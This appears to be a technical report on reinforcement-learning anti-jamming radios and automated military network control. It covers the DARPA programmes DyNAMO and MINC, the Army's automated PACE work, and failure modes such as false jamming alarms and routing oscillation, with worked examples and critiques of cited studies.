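A conventional hopping radio follows its sequence whatever the jammer does. A learned radio adapts to the jammer, usually through reinforcement learning. It repeats a short loop:

1. It senses its situation, for example whether the last message got through, how much power arrived, or which channels were busy. This description is the state, s.
2. It chooses an action, a, such as a channel, a transmit power and a waveform.
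3. It gets a reward, r, such as a point for a delivered message or the data rate it achieved.
4. It updates its estimate of how well that action works in that state.

In Q-learning, a common version, the radio keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard update:

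Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for any action a′ in that state. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Sagduyu and colleagues set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.95. Suppose the table gives channel 3 a value of 2.0, the message gets through for a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has a value of 3.0. The reward plus the discounted future value is 1 + 0.95 × 3.0 = 3.85. The estimate moves a tenth of the way from 2.0 to 3.85, which makes it 2.185.

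The radio usually takes the action with the highest value, but it sometimes has to try a random one, or it would never detect that a channel it had stopped using is clear again. It loses some messages in these trials. When there are too many states for a table, as when the state is a continuous power reading, a neural network called a deep Q-network estimates the values instead.

Jamming is hard to detect because messages can also fail when a vehicle drives behind a hill or too many friendly radios share a channel. Machine learning can help distinguish jamming from these other causes. *JamShield* (2025) trained detectors on attacks with real radios in an 80-square-metre laboratory. But *O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity* (2026) found that learned detectors could miss jamming in a network environment unlike the one they were trained in. Training in several environments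 improved them substantially. An alternative method in the study, SEM, kept detecting the jamming but raised more false alarms.

The receiver also has to tune to the channel the transmitter has chosen. In keyed hopping, both ends follow a shared sequence. A radio that learns which channels to use can send its choice over a control channel, but the enemy may jam that channel. Alternatively, both ends can run the same model, but this fails if they sense different conditions.

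### Four channels and one jammer

A simple game shows when learning helps. In each time slot, the radio picks one of four equally good channels and the jammer blocks one. If the radio picks at random, the jammer blocks its channel a quarter of the time, so 75% of messages get through.

Suppose the jammer sweeps through channels 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. A Q-learner that can detect which channel the jammer last blocked will learn that 3 comes after 2, and so on. It soon avoids the next channel every time, and its success rate approaches 100%.

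If the enemy has recorded the learner's behaviour, or trained a copy of it, it can predict the learner's next choice. A learner that always takes the action with the highest value can then be jammed on each channel before it moves there. Its success rate drops towards zero, far below that of random hopping. The learner will change its choices after enough losses, but a good predictor will learn the new pattern too.

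Random hopping guarantees a minimum success rate, which the learner doesn't. If the radio picks among four channels with fixed probabilities and the jammer knows them, the jammer will block the most likely channel. With probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, only 60% of messages get through. The most likely channel always has a probability of at least 25%, so the radio can't guarantee a success rate above 75%, and it can guarantee 75% only by making all four channels equally likely. Game theorists call this the minimax strategy because it has the best worst case.

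A designer can mix the two approaches by having the radio hop at random some of the time and otherwise follow what it has learned:

| Share of random hops | Success against a sweep | Success against a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 95% | 15% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 100% | 75% | 75% |

A radio needs a lot of randomness to be safe from a jammer that predicts its hops perfectly. Real jammers predict less well, so less may be enough, but the designer can't know how good the enemy's predictions will be. One option is to use the learned pattern while it clearly beats 75%, and switch to random hopping when it doesn't. An enemy could try to exploit this rule too, by sweeping until the radio returns to the learned pattern.

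The game leaves out differences between channels. If one is noisy and another is clear, using them equally wastes capacity, so learning which channels work well is useful even when the jammer is unpredictable. The radio then has to balance using the best channels against becoming easier for the jammer to predict.

### DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a public contest for intelligent radios from 2016 to 2019. It aimed to replace slow, manual allocation of frequencies with radio networks that share them as needed. Teams competed on Colosseum, an emulator that reproduces in hardware how signals travel between radios, without sending them over the air. According to US Ignite's *Spectrum Collaboration Challenge Championship Dominates MWC LA Stage*, Colosseum had 128 software-defined radios, which do in software much of what other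 radios do in fixed circuits.

At the second preliminary event of DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which began in December 2018, each team's radio played 105 matches in groups of three to five. Programme manager Paul Tilghman said afterwards that DARPA had for the first time seen "autonomous collaboration outperform the status quo for spectrum management" (Space Daily, *DARPA awards 6 teams during final Spectrum Collaboration Challenge Qualifier*). Ten teams reached the final in Los Angeles in October 2019, where GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won the $2 million first prize (DARPA, 2019). It beat a Vanderbilt team by one point, according to RCR Wireless.

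To do well, the radios had to provide stable service, protect existing users of the band and cooperate with competitors. The contest is good evidence that software can share a crowded band without a human planner, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle jamming. The rival teams wanted points for their own traffic, while a jammer wants the other side's messages to fail and gains nothing from cooperating.

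### Recent studies of learned anti-jamming

The Army-funded study by Sagduyu and colleagues simulated one radio link and a reactive jammer that transmits when it senses power above a threshold. The learning algorithm's only input was whether the jammer had blocked the last transmission. In the basic test, the radio had one channel and could choose among 101 power levels, and its reward was the theoretical capacity of the link.

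The learner learned to keep its power low enough to stay under the threshold without being told where the threshold was. When the simulated jammer began receiving the signal more strongly, jamming rose sharply, and the learner cut its power and recovered quickly. With an error-free sensor on the jammer, it scored 36,552 over the whole run, compared with 429 for a radio fixed at full power.

That is a weak comparison, because a radio at full power triggers the jammer in every slot. By the paper's formulas, a radio fixed at 19% of full power would never have triggered the jammer and would have scored about 30,700, or 84% of the learner's total. The main benefit of learning was that nobody had to know the right setting beforehand. In a version with two channels and a choice of modulation (how many bits each symbol carries), the learner scored 43,737, against 22,195 for a radio with fixed settings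 that periodically changed channel. The study did not compare the learner with random hopping at a sensible power.

When several radios operate together, they need to coordinate to stay quiet enough to avoid jamming. *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models a jammer that senses the combined power of all the radios on its channel, so two drones could trigger it together even if each transmits at low enough power to avoid triggering it alone.

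Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, simulated a drone with 16 channels. Their jammer counted how often the drone switched between each pair of channels, in each direction, then jammed the channel it was most likely to use next. The deep Q-network, which chose the drone's channels, lost 2 points whenever the drone was jammed and otherwise earned about 1, plus a small bonus for using the channels evenly. The drone's transmissions got through 96.3% of the time when the jamming was stronger than the signal, and 97.3% when it was half as strong.

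The paper does not compare its result with random hopping, which would avoid the jammer on 15 of every 16 hops, or 93.75% of the time. The success rates in its training table appear to be cumulative, in which case 93.0% after 600 hops means 42 hits and 96.86% after 1,400 means 44. The jammer would then have hit the drone only twice in the last 800 hops, compared with about 50 times for a random hopper. The network had probably learned to dodge a jammer with a fixed prediction rule, much as a learner dodges a sweep, rather than to hop almost uniformly at random, which is the paper's explanation. A hopper can use every channel equally often and still follow a predictable order, so a different predictor might have done much better against this network. Other figures in the paper also give reason for caution, since one table shows a clearer signal under the stronger jamming.

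Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers*, made the strongest comparison of the three studies. They simulated 12 channels of varying quality over 10,000 time slots, with a jammer that predicts the radio's preferences and blocks one channel per slot. Random hopping would land on the jammed channel 8.3% of the time. An existing learning method did so about twice as often, 17.2% of the time, because it chose good channels more often and so became predictable.

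Their own method switches between two models of channel quality, one shared across all conditions and one with separate parts for different conditions. When the choice between models also took into account the predicted risk of jamming, hits fell to 13.4% with almost no loss in data rate, at 3.24 Mbit/s. A stricter version adjusts the channel probabilities before each transmission, just enough to keep the predicted chance of a hit under a set limit. This reduced hits to 10.8% and kept 96% of the data rate. Tightening the limit until hits were almost as rare as under random hopping reduced the rate to 2.66 Mbit/s, a loss of about 18%.

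In this simulation, accepting some extra jamming to use better channels was therefore worthwhile. It would be less so against a jammer that could block half the band, or for messages so urgent that losing one matters more than the average data rate. As expected, controlling the risk gave no advantage against a jammer that chose channels at random.

The simulation also gives the strict version the probability that the jammer will attack each channel, which a real radio would not know. If those probabilities are wrong by up to five percentage points, the chance of a hit can exceed the limit by as much. The jammer also picks its target before the radio chooses, so the guarantee does not cover a jammer fast enough to react to the current transmission.

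### From simulation to real radios

None of these three studies used real radios, and Chen and Zhou list tests on software-defined radios as future work. The three studies show what an algorithm can learn against a jammer that follows programmed rules, but they do not predict how many messages would get through in the field.

Emulators can reproduce some of the physics of jamming. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) reports that jamming a Wi-Fi link reduced signal quality by about 65% both over the air and in the Colosseum emulator. This supports using emulators to study the effects of a known jammer, but the experiment did not test whether a learned policy can cope with an unfamiliar one.

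Models trained on synthetic radio data can do much worse on real data. *CSI Simulation* (2026) cites a system for locating transmitters whose error grew from 25 metres on synthetic data to 184 metres on real measurements. Locating a transmitter differs from avoiding a jammer, but both depend on how well the simulated signals match what a receiver picks up.

Researchers have tested related methods on hardware. *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (2026) used three small software-defined radios indoors, less than a metre apart, to test whether an adversary using machine learning could detect its countermeasures. This setup includes the imperfections of real circuits, but not the effects of hills, moving vehicles or a jammer 25 km away.

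Developers can prepare the software for unfamiliar conditions by training it across many simulated environments with different settings, which the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) calls domain randomisation. They can also calibrate the simulator with field measurements and then retrain the software. Both approaches help most when the developers have guessed roughly what the enemy will do.

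Learning from scratch in the field would be slow. Sagduyu and colleagues ran their learner for 20,000 episodes of 200 transmissions, or 4 million decisions. A radio making 100 decisions a second would need about 11 hours to make that many, and it would lose real messages while it experimented. For networks in general, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training on recorded data, filters that block unsafe actions, and "shadow mode", in which the software proposes actions without controlling anything. Shadow mode is limited against reactive jammers because they respond to what the radio actually transmits. A channel that looked clear might not have stayed clear if the radio had used it.

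## Automated control of the wider network

An anti-jamming radio protects its own link, but a brigade has many different radios, plus satellite and cellular connections, and somebody has to decide which messages each one carries. People have traditionally made most of these decisions before the mission. Engineers optimise most settings offline for the situation they expect and load them into the equipment, according to *DyNAMO*, DARPA's page on a research programme that ended with field tests in 2020. The settings include data rates, transmit power and the gateways where one network hands data to another. They cannot adapt if the enemy does something the engineers did not expect.

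Static networks are easier to design and field, and they give a commander a network tailored to the mission, Munoz reports in *DARPA seeks predictive battlefield network capability*. The article draws on an interview with Brian DeCleene, chief scientist at BAE Systems' research arm, which develops automated networks.

When a link fails, the operator works down the PACE plan by hand. At each step, the operator has to rule out a loose cable, switch to the next method, and hope that the other end has done the same. If each step takes five minutes and the enemy has jammed the first three methods, the unit loses 15 minutes before it sends a runner with the message.

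Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane, commander of the Army's I Corps, told a conference in August 2026 that traditional PACE plans "are dead" (Breaking Defense, *Picking up the PACE*). He argued that a sequence of manual steps is "useless against concurrent multi-band jamming", in which the enemy jams several frequency bands at once. He warned that any transmission can give away a unit's position.

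McFarlane wants to replace the list with a "polymorphic C2 mesh". Software would split each message into encrypted pieces and send them simultaneously over several kinds of link, such as low-power radio networks and satellite constellations like Starlink. It would hide some of the traffic in commercial networks. Breaking Defense described the Army as "toying with" these methods and reported no test results.

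### When all the backups fail together

Suppose a unit has four radio links, and each one independently fails 10% of the time because of faults such as a broken antenna. All four fail together with a probability of 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 5% chance that the enemy jams all four at once, the probability of losing every link rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 5%, which is about 500 times as high.

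Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a fifth radio that the same jammer can reach would barely change the 5%. Adding a runner would halve it, even if half of all runners never arrived, because jamming does not stop them. The calculation supports McFarlane's complaint about relying on backups that the enemy can jam together, but it also shows why the runner, the last line of the old plan, is worth keeping. His mesh would help to the extent that it adds links the jammer cannot reach.

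Splitting a message can also make it less likely to arrive. With the same four links and no common jamming, the options compare like this:

| How the software sends the message | Data sent | Chance that it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message on one link | 1× | 90% |
| A quarter on each link, with no spare | 1× | 66% |
| A coded half on each link, any two of which rebuild the message | 2× | 99.6% |
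| A full copy on each link | 4× | 99.99% |

Without redundancy, the message is lost if any one link fails. The coded version handles link failures much better, and an enemy who intercepts one link gets only part of the message. But transmitting on four links gives the enemy four signals to find, which is the danger McFarlane warned about. Low power and commercial cover reduce that risk, but how much depends on the enemy's sensors.

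### The controller's loop

A network controller is the software that does the operator's job of watching links and moving traffic. Chan, Graves and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Networking and Cybersecurity for Resilient Networking*, organise the Army Research Laboratory's work on this around a cycle of learning the state of the network, planning a change and executing it. In more detail, a controller would repeat these steps:

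1. Measure the links. Radios report things like delay, lost packets and signal strength, and the reports themselves use capacity. If 40 radios each send a 20-byte record on ten neighbours every second, they produce 40 × 10 × 20 × 8 = 64,000 bits per second, enough to fill a 64 kbit/s link. Reporting every ten seconds cuts this to 6.4 kbit/s, but some of the data will be ten seconds old.
2. Estimate their state. One bad reading may only mean that a truck drove past, so the software averages several. Suppose each new estimate is 80% the old estimate and 20% the latest reading. When a link falls from 10 to 2 Mbit/s, the estimate takes ten readings to drop below 3. With equal weights it takes four, but the software then reacts more to passing trucks.
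3. Predict demand. A planned artillery strike will produce a burst of orders and drone video, and the controller can reserve capacity if it has the plan.
4. Choose routes and priorities for each kind of traffic.
5. Push the change to the radios. Both ends of a link have to switch together. If the command reaches only one end, the controller has cut a working link.
6. Check the result, and go back to the old settings if the new ones are worse.

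The estimate in step 2 becomes harder as the network grows. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) proposes one network across land, sea, air and space. The network would base routing decisions on a digital twin, a live software model of conditions on every link. The paper notes that such twins are established on land and under development for satellite networks, but treats a twin that covers every domain in real time as an open problem.

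### Rules, optimisation and machine learning

A controller can choose routes by following fixed rules, such as "if the satellite link loses more than a fifth of its packets for ten seconds, move to high-frequency radio". An officer can read these rules before the mission and predict what the software will do. But somebody has to foresee each situation. Four links that can each be up or down have 16 possible combinations, and 20 links have about a million.

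Optimisation can handle combinations that nobody listed. The programmer defines a score and a set of limits, and the software searches within those limits for the allocation with the best score. A poorly chosen score or inaccurate measurements can lead to a poor allocation.

Machine learning can learn patterns that nobody has written down, such as which links tend to fail in a particular valley. *Continual Learning to Generalize Forwarding Strategies for Diverse Mobile Wireless Networks* (2025) applies it to forwarding data through networks of moving radios. A learned controller may do badly in a network unlike those in its training, as the learned jamming detectors did. In 2022 Chan and colleagues wrote that researchers did not yet know how much advanced analytics, including machine learning, could benefit tactical networks.

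The methods can also be combined. For example, a learned model might predict how much each link will carry in the next minute, an optimiser might divide up that capacity, and a fixed rule might stop either from cutting off fire missions.

Companies tend to call all of this AI, regardless of the method. *OrchestRAN* (2022), for example, describes software for "orchestrated intelligence" in cellular networks. The software decides where in the network to run each application by solving an optimisation problem, using techniques that reduce the number of variables and search through branches of possible solutions. The researchers tested it on the Colosseum emulator with seven base stations and 42 users, where it cut control traffic on one interface by a factor of up to 2.6. This is a useful result for optimisation, but the test used a civilian type of network that was not under attack.

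### Sharing a link that has lost capacity

The usual way to write the allocation problem is:

maximise Σ wᵢUᵢ(xᵢ), with Σ xᵢ ≤ c on every link

- xᵢ is the data rate that the controller gives to traffic of type i.
- Uᵢ(xᵢ) is how useful that rate is, here from 0 to 1.
- wᵢ is the weight, meaning how much that type of traffic matters to the mission.
- c is the link's capacity, which limits the total rate of all the traffic that uses it.

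Suppose jamming cuts a link from 10 Mbit/s to 2 Mbit/s. Fire missions, the orders to artillery, have a weight of 100. They need 0.1 Mbit/s and are useless at any lower rate. Position reports from 250 vehicles have a weight of 20. They need 0.4 Mbit/s for one 200-byte report per vehicle per second, and their usefulness falls in proportion to their frequency. Video has a weight of 16. It needs 6 Mbit/s for full quality or 1.6 Mbit/s for a poor picture that is half as useful, and it does not play below 1.6 Mbit/s.

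| Allocation | Fire missions (Mbit/s) | Position reports (Mbit/s) | Video (Mbit/s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before jamming | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 136 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.85 | 14 |
| Strict priority | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 (does not play) | 120 |
| Best score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 123 |

Equal cuts perform very badly because the fire missions arrive too late. Strict priority, a simple rule that serves the most important traffic first, gets within three points of the best score. The optimiser gains those three points by slowing position reports to one every 1.3 seconds, which frees just enough capacity for poor-quality video.

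The gap grows with more links. Suppose there is a second link of 1 Mbit/s and the video cannot be split between links. A rule that puts the most important traffic on the fastest link leaves 1.5 Mbit/s free on that link and 1 Mbit/s on the other, so the video still does not play and the score stays at 120. An optimiser moves the fire missions and position reports to the slow link and gives the fast one to the video, for a score of 128.

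Video makes the search harder because its usefulness jumps at 1.6 Mbit/s. Raising the video from 1.50 to 1.55 Mbit/s slows the position reports and gains nothing, so software that only tests small changes never reaches 1.6. It has to compare whole combinations, which takes longer. Small changes would lead to the best allocation if each extra megabit were worth less than the one before.

The formula also doesn't specify how to set the weights. If the video's weight were below 10, the best choice would be to drop it. Researchers hope to derive weights from what engineers call intent, an objective that a person specifies and software translates into settings. *Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks* (2026), a paper on civilian networks, describes a hierarchy in which each level breaks an intent into smaller ones for the networks below it. According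 to the paper, these smaller intents can overlap or conflict. A commander's original intents can also conflict, as when the commander asks for both reliable communications and low emissions.

George Mason University's *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command and Control (IBODC2)* describes a project that applies intent-based networking to military C2. The project aims to create several pathways for achieving a commander's intent, instead of relying on an architecture that planners define centrally in advance. But the tactical version is less mature than the civilian one. The 2020 survey *Software-Defined Multi-domain Tactical Networks* found that researchers had done little work on measuring service quality and prioritizing traffic in tactical networks, and had not fully investigated self-repairing networks.

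### DyNAMO and the other programmes behind MINC

DARPA's main attempt to build such a controller for JADC2 is Mission-Integrated Network Control (MINC), which draws on several earlier programmes. The best documented of these is Dynamic Network Adaptation for Mission Optimization (DyNAMO).

DyNAMO was a response to aircraft radios that could not communicate with each other because their signal formats and security differed. Gateways could translate between them, but DARPA (2015) said in its call for bids that these had limited capability and did not let high-rate data flow freely between types of aircraft. One of the contractors was Vencore Labs (later Perspecta Labs, then Peraton Labs). Its contract, worth over $2.5 million with options, was to optimise radios and networks in adverse conditions, according to Intelligence Community News' *Vencore Labs wins prime contract for DARPA’s DyNAMO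 program*.

The programme ended with over-the-air tests near Rome, New York (DARPA, 2020). The DyNAMO software connected Link 16, Tactical Targeting Network Technology (TTNT), Common Data Link and Wi-Fi networks. In one test, the team disabled a radio that was carrying data over TTNT on a moving node. The software automatically shifted the traffic to Link 16, "without skipping a beat", according to programme manager Aaron Kofford.

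This is evidence that software can move traffic between military radios that were not designed to work together, and the software was light enough to run on phones and tablets. But DARPA's account gives no switching times, message losses or data rates. A radio that someone has switched off is also easier to diagnose than one that jamming has slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. And if the backup link is slower than the one that failed, the software must also decide which traffic to drop.

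DARPA announced that the technology was moving to Naval Air Systems Command and the Marine Corps, which planned to run it on a multi-channel radio for aircraft and ground vehicles. The announcement describes a fielding plan and does not show how many units received the software.

DARPA (2021) named three other predecessors: SHARE, SoSITE STITCHES and Network UP. It credited the four programmes jointly with making radios and messages compatible, securing individual packets of data, and separating control messages from the data they manage. This separation may let a controller send a radio new instructions even when the link carrying its data has failed.

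### Mission-Integrated Network Control

DARPA launched MINC in spring 2021, saying that military networks were manually configured, prone to error and hard to scale up, and that nothing existed to control several interconnected networks dynamically. It wanted software that would configure them automatically, whatever radios they used. The solicitation, copied in HigherGov's *Mission-Integrated Network Control (MINC)* (2021), divides the research into three areas:

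- Secure Control Overlay is an "always-on" layer of software on top of existing networks. Through it, the controller finds out which radios, computers and storage are available and changes their settings.
- Distributed Network Orchestration configures these resources and directs the flow of information across all the networks together. This is the allocation problem, with storage and computing added.
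- Mission Integration works out which flows of information matter most to the mission, and so supplies something like the weights.

The overlay uses software-defined networking, in which a separate controller directs how devices forward data instead of each device working out its own routes. Commercial versions mostly manage one kind of equipment, but MINC has to manage many kinds through one overlay, including old radios not designed for outside control. The overlay's own messages also have to travel over the links that the enemy is jamming, so "always-on" is a goal that the software cannot guarantee.

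Three teams won contracts, and DARPA's *MINC Program Aims to Enable Critical Data Flow Even in Contested Environments* (2022) lists their members:

- CACI, with Nokia Bell Labs, Network Centric Solutions and Phoel Technology Solutions
- BAE Systems, with AIMdyn, Apogee Research, RAM Laboratories and the University of California, Santa Barbara
- Peraton Labs, with Charles River Analytics, Scientific Systems Company and the University of Memphis

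The original contracts came to about $64 million. BAE Systems (2022) announced $24 million, Peraton (2022) up to $20 million, and Shephard Media's *CACI joins the MINC club* reported $20.41 million for CACI.

Peraton has published the most about its design, which combines a control overlay, a distributed system that "reasons over battlespace resources", software that translates mission intent into network objectives, and a display meant to reduce operators' workload. Peraton also promised a development kit so that others could write applications for MINC. BAE's software is supposed to "anticipate, configure, and control" resources, which suggests that it forecasts conditions as well as reacting to them. Neither company says how much of this relies on machine learning and how much on optimisation, although Peraton lists machine learning among its areas of expertise.

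DARPA planned 18 months for Phase 1, in which the teams would build a basic working version and demonstrate it in a military laboratory. Phase 2 would take 12 months and add a demonstration that mixed real equipment with simulators. In Phase 3, also 12 months, the teams would develop the software with the organisations that might adopt it, followed by six months of transition work.

The programme seems to have run late. BAE Systems (2024) announced its $6 million Phase 2 contract in October 2024, about 32 months after DOD announced the company's original award. In January 2024, Military + Aerospace Electronics' *Peraton Labs Moves Forward in Developing Self-Healing Networks* (2024) reported a further $9.5 million order for Peraton, with work due to finish by February 2025.

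BAE's Phase 2 award appears to be the last announced milestone, and there is no public evidence of whether MINC works. DARPA's *MINC* page lists the programme's aims but no test results, and it names no service that has adopted the software. HigherGov's *Command, Control and Communications Systems*, a summary of DARPA's budget, mentions that MINC supports a government-owned repository of communications software for CJADC2, so parts of it may survive there. The budget line that funded MINC falls to zero in the fiscal 2026 request, but DARPA was moving that line's work to new lines, so the zero does not mean that it cancelled the programme.

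### The Army's automated PACE software

The Army has pursued the narrower goal of automating the PACE plan itself. Perspecta Labs won the work. Defence Industries' *Perspecta Labs to Provide Modular Radio Frequency Communications Solution* describes a "decision engine" that selects a link and switches to it, using a data model that collects information about the network. A $13 million follow-on award came in November 2020, according to WashingtonExec (2020).

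The software was meant to set up radios at the start of a mission and switch links later. Perspecta, which was selling the software, called the existing manual steps "burdensome and error-prone" in a press release carried by Defence Industries. Shephard Media's *US Army sets the pace for tactical communications software* explained that the controller would look for paths with less congestion or no jamming.

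The software would also have to respect classification levels. A secret message cannot move to an unclassified radio just because that radio has the best signal, so the software has to rule out some links before it compares the rest. Defense Advancement's *Agile, Modular RF Communications Solution to be developed for U.S. Army* reports that Perspecta planned to handle this for voice and data, and to test the software in the Army's Integrated Tactical Network with the mapping applications soldiers already use.

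Perspecta said the software used machine learning and AI but did not explain what they were used for. Ranking four links by measured delay and loss does not require either. Machine learning might help predict which link is about to fail, or distinguish jamming from congestion, but the company's announcements do not describe such a function or give any test results.

The Army later asked industry for prototypes of "adaptive PACE" (A-PACE), which would use AI to choose the best option, suggesting that the earlier work had not fully met the need. Munoz reports in *US Army developing prototype A-PACE software* that the Army also wanted hardware and software to connect at least two dissimilar radio networks and convert between analogue voice, digital voice and internet data. This conversion is ordinary engineering, but without it the AI would have fewer links to choose from. For example, an analogue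 radio with a perfect signal is no use as a backup if headquarters can only receive digital voice.

Automated PACE addresses part of McFarlane's objection. Software can test four links in seconds, so a unit would not lose 15 minutes to manual steps. But the software still searches for a single working link, so if the enemy has jammed all four, the unit only learns sooner that it has none.

### NGC2 and Project Overmatch

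Less is public about automation in the programmes meant to equip units. The Army's notice on NGC2, summarised in Sweetspot's *Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) Capability Characteristics*, draws on a 2024 network experiment called NetMod-X. The Army concluded that its existing systems could not carry the data NGC2 requires. It wanted applications that put less strain on tactical networks, computing split between locations, and new transport and waveforms with lower latency.

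These capacity findings limit what automation can achieve, because a controller can allocate 2 Mbit/s sensibly but cannot increase it to 10 Mbit/s. If NGC2's applications routinely need more than the radios can carry, the controller will mostly be selecting what to drop, and better applications or radios may help more than a better algorithm. It is unclear from the notice whether NGC2's transport layer will choose links using rules, optimisation or machine learning.

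The same question is open for Project Overmatch, since the Navy has disclosed little about how it works. Ships far apart depend heavily on satellites and long-range radio, so automatic switching between links would be an obvious feature, but this is an inference from the Navy's needs, not a description of the software.

### Central and distributed control

A central controller collects measurements from the whole network and computes one plan. It can find allocations that no single radio could, such as moving fire missions to a slow link to make room for another unit's video. But it needs working links to collect the measurements and send out the plan. Suppose measurements take one second to arrive, the computation takes two, and the commands take another second. If a jammer changes frequency every three seconds, every plan is out of date when it reaches the radios.

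Under distributed control, each radio or vehicle makes its own decisions. This is faster and leaves no single point of failure for the enemy to destroy. DyNAMO took this approach to gateways, which connect different networks. Previously, one large aircraft usually carried all the radios and served as the gateway, but DyNAMO let every node running its software act as one. However, each node has only local information, so ten vehicles that detect the same lightly loaded relay may all move their traffic to it at once.

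In *MON*, Spang, Sabnis and colleagues (2017) combined the two approaches for organisations with several sites connected over the internet. DeCleene, who later spoke for BAE's work on MINC, was a co-author. A slow planner uses a model of the network to compute the routes that maximise value to the mission, and a fast local controller reacts to problems. The study found that neither was enough alone, because the planner could take too long to react and the local controller could not solve problems with jumps in usefulness like the video's. Together they came close to the best possible score in a wide range of conditions. Those conditions did not include radio links that drop out for an hour, and *Software-Defined Multi-domain Tactical Networks* describes the connections between tactical devices as "unpredictable and unreliable".

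A hybrid still needs a rule for what happens when jamming splits the network. For example, jamming might split a battalion of 20 vehicles into a group of 12 with the central controller and a group of eight without one. The eight could follow the last plan they received, which gets steadily worse as they move, or choose their own controller.

If each group has its own controller, both may assign the same radio channels and interfere with each other, because a signal too weak to carry messages between the groups can still disrupt reception. A common safeguard in distributed computing is to let only a group with more than half the members run the central controller. The group of 12 vehicles would then keep its controller, and the group of eight would fall back on local rules. If the network split into groups of seven, seven and six, no group would have a majority, and all 20 vehicles would fall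 back on local rules.

Planners could instead reserve channels in advance, for example by giving each company five of ten channels to use whenever they lose contact. This avoids the conflict but wastes capacity if one company has little to send. It also assumes that the network splits along company lines, but a jammer or a hill may well divide it differently.

When the groups reconnect, their controllers have to agree on one plan before either changes the shared links, or each may undo the other's settings. MINC's design calls for distributed orchestration, so its teams must have faced this problem, but neither DARPA nor the contractors have published how their software handles a split network.

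## How automated network management fails without an attack

A controller that can reroute a brigade's traffic in seconds can cut off a unit just as quickly, even without an attack. Network engineers have known about most of these failures for decades and have remedies for them, but the remedies take time or capacity, which are both scarce for a unit under jamming.

### Telling a jammer from a broken cable

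When a link goes dead, a controller may be unable to tell whether the cause is a jammer, a hill, a flat battery or a loose cable. If it mistakes a loose cable for jamming, the unit might change frequency, move or stop transmitting, but the link will stay down until a soldier reconnects the cable. If it makes the opposite mistake, a soldier wastes time checking connectors while the jamming continues.

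Suppose jamming causes 20 of every 100 outages, and a detector correctly flags 90% of those as jamming but also wrongly flags 15% of the other 80. It raises 18 correct alarms and 12 false ones, so 40% of its alarms are false.

As with the rare targets in the drone example, a larger share of alarms are false when jamming is rarer. About three quarters are false if jamming causes 5% of outages, compared with one in ten if it causes 60%. A detector that looks excellent in an exercise with constant jamming may therefore give mostly false alarms in a quiet sector. It may also make more errors in a network unlike its training environment, as described earlier.

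The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait for more evidence. *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025) describes a detector for 5G networks that averages the error rate over the most recent blocks of data. Averaging over more blocks reduces false alarms but makes short bursts of jamming harder to catch. The detector in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming* (2026) needs 75 high readings in a row, which the paper says takes about 0.6 seconds. (Its formula gives 30 microseconds, so each reading probably takes about 8 milliseconds.) A burst shorter than 0.6 seconds would not raise the alarm.

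Software can also have a radio measure how much of its transmitted power reflects back from the antenna, which often reveals a bad cable. It can query neighbouring radios to check whether they lost the same frequencies at the same moment, which would point to jamming. But the power test requires a transmission that an enemy might locate, and the neighbouring radios can reply only over a link that still works.

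With 40% false alarms, it makes sense to base the response on how much harm a mistake would do. Trying another frequency does little harm, so software can do it on weak evidence. Moving a command post should require much stronger evidence.

### Everyone moves at once

Suppose twelve units each send 1 Mbit/s and can use either of two 10 Mbit/s links. All twelve start on link A, overloading it and leaving link B empty. Each unit's software detects the overload and switches the unit to B. This overloads B and empties A, so they all switch back. Half the total capacity is idle at any moment, and the busy link falls 2 Mbit behind every second. After ten seconds, new messages wait two seconds in the queue.

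Engineers call this oscillation and reduce it by damping, which limits how far the system moves at each step. In this example, the system could move a quarter of the units on the busier link every ten seconds, and only when the links differ by more than two units.

| Time | Units on A and B without damping | Units on A and B with damping |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 and 0 | 12 and 0 |
| 10 seconds | 0 and 12 | 9 and 3 |
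| 20 seconds | 12 and 0 | 7 and 5 |
| 30 seconds | 0 and 12 | 7 and 5 |

The damped version removes the overload after one step and settles after two. But if jamming cuts link A completely, moving a quarter of the remaining units every ten seconds still leaves three on the dead link after 50 seconds, even without the two-unit threshold. A better rule would move units off a dead link immediately and use damping only for congestion. The software would then have to distinguish a dead link from a very congested one, and it could get that diagnosis wrong too.

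ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the internet, had routing problems without being attacked. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes the routing method the network used from 1979. Each switching computer measured the delay on its outgoing links, averaged it over ten seconds, and reported significant changes to all the others, which recalculated their routes as soon as they received the report. This worked well in light traffic, when a link's delay hardly depended on how many messages used it. In heavy traffic, the measured delay was a poor guide to the delay after the computers had changed their routes in response.

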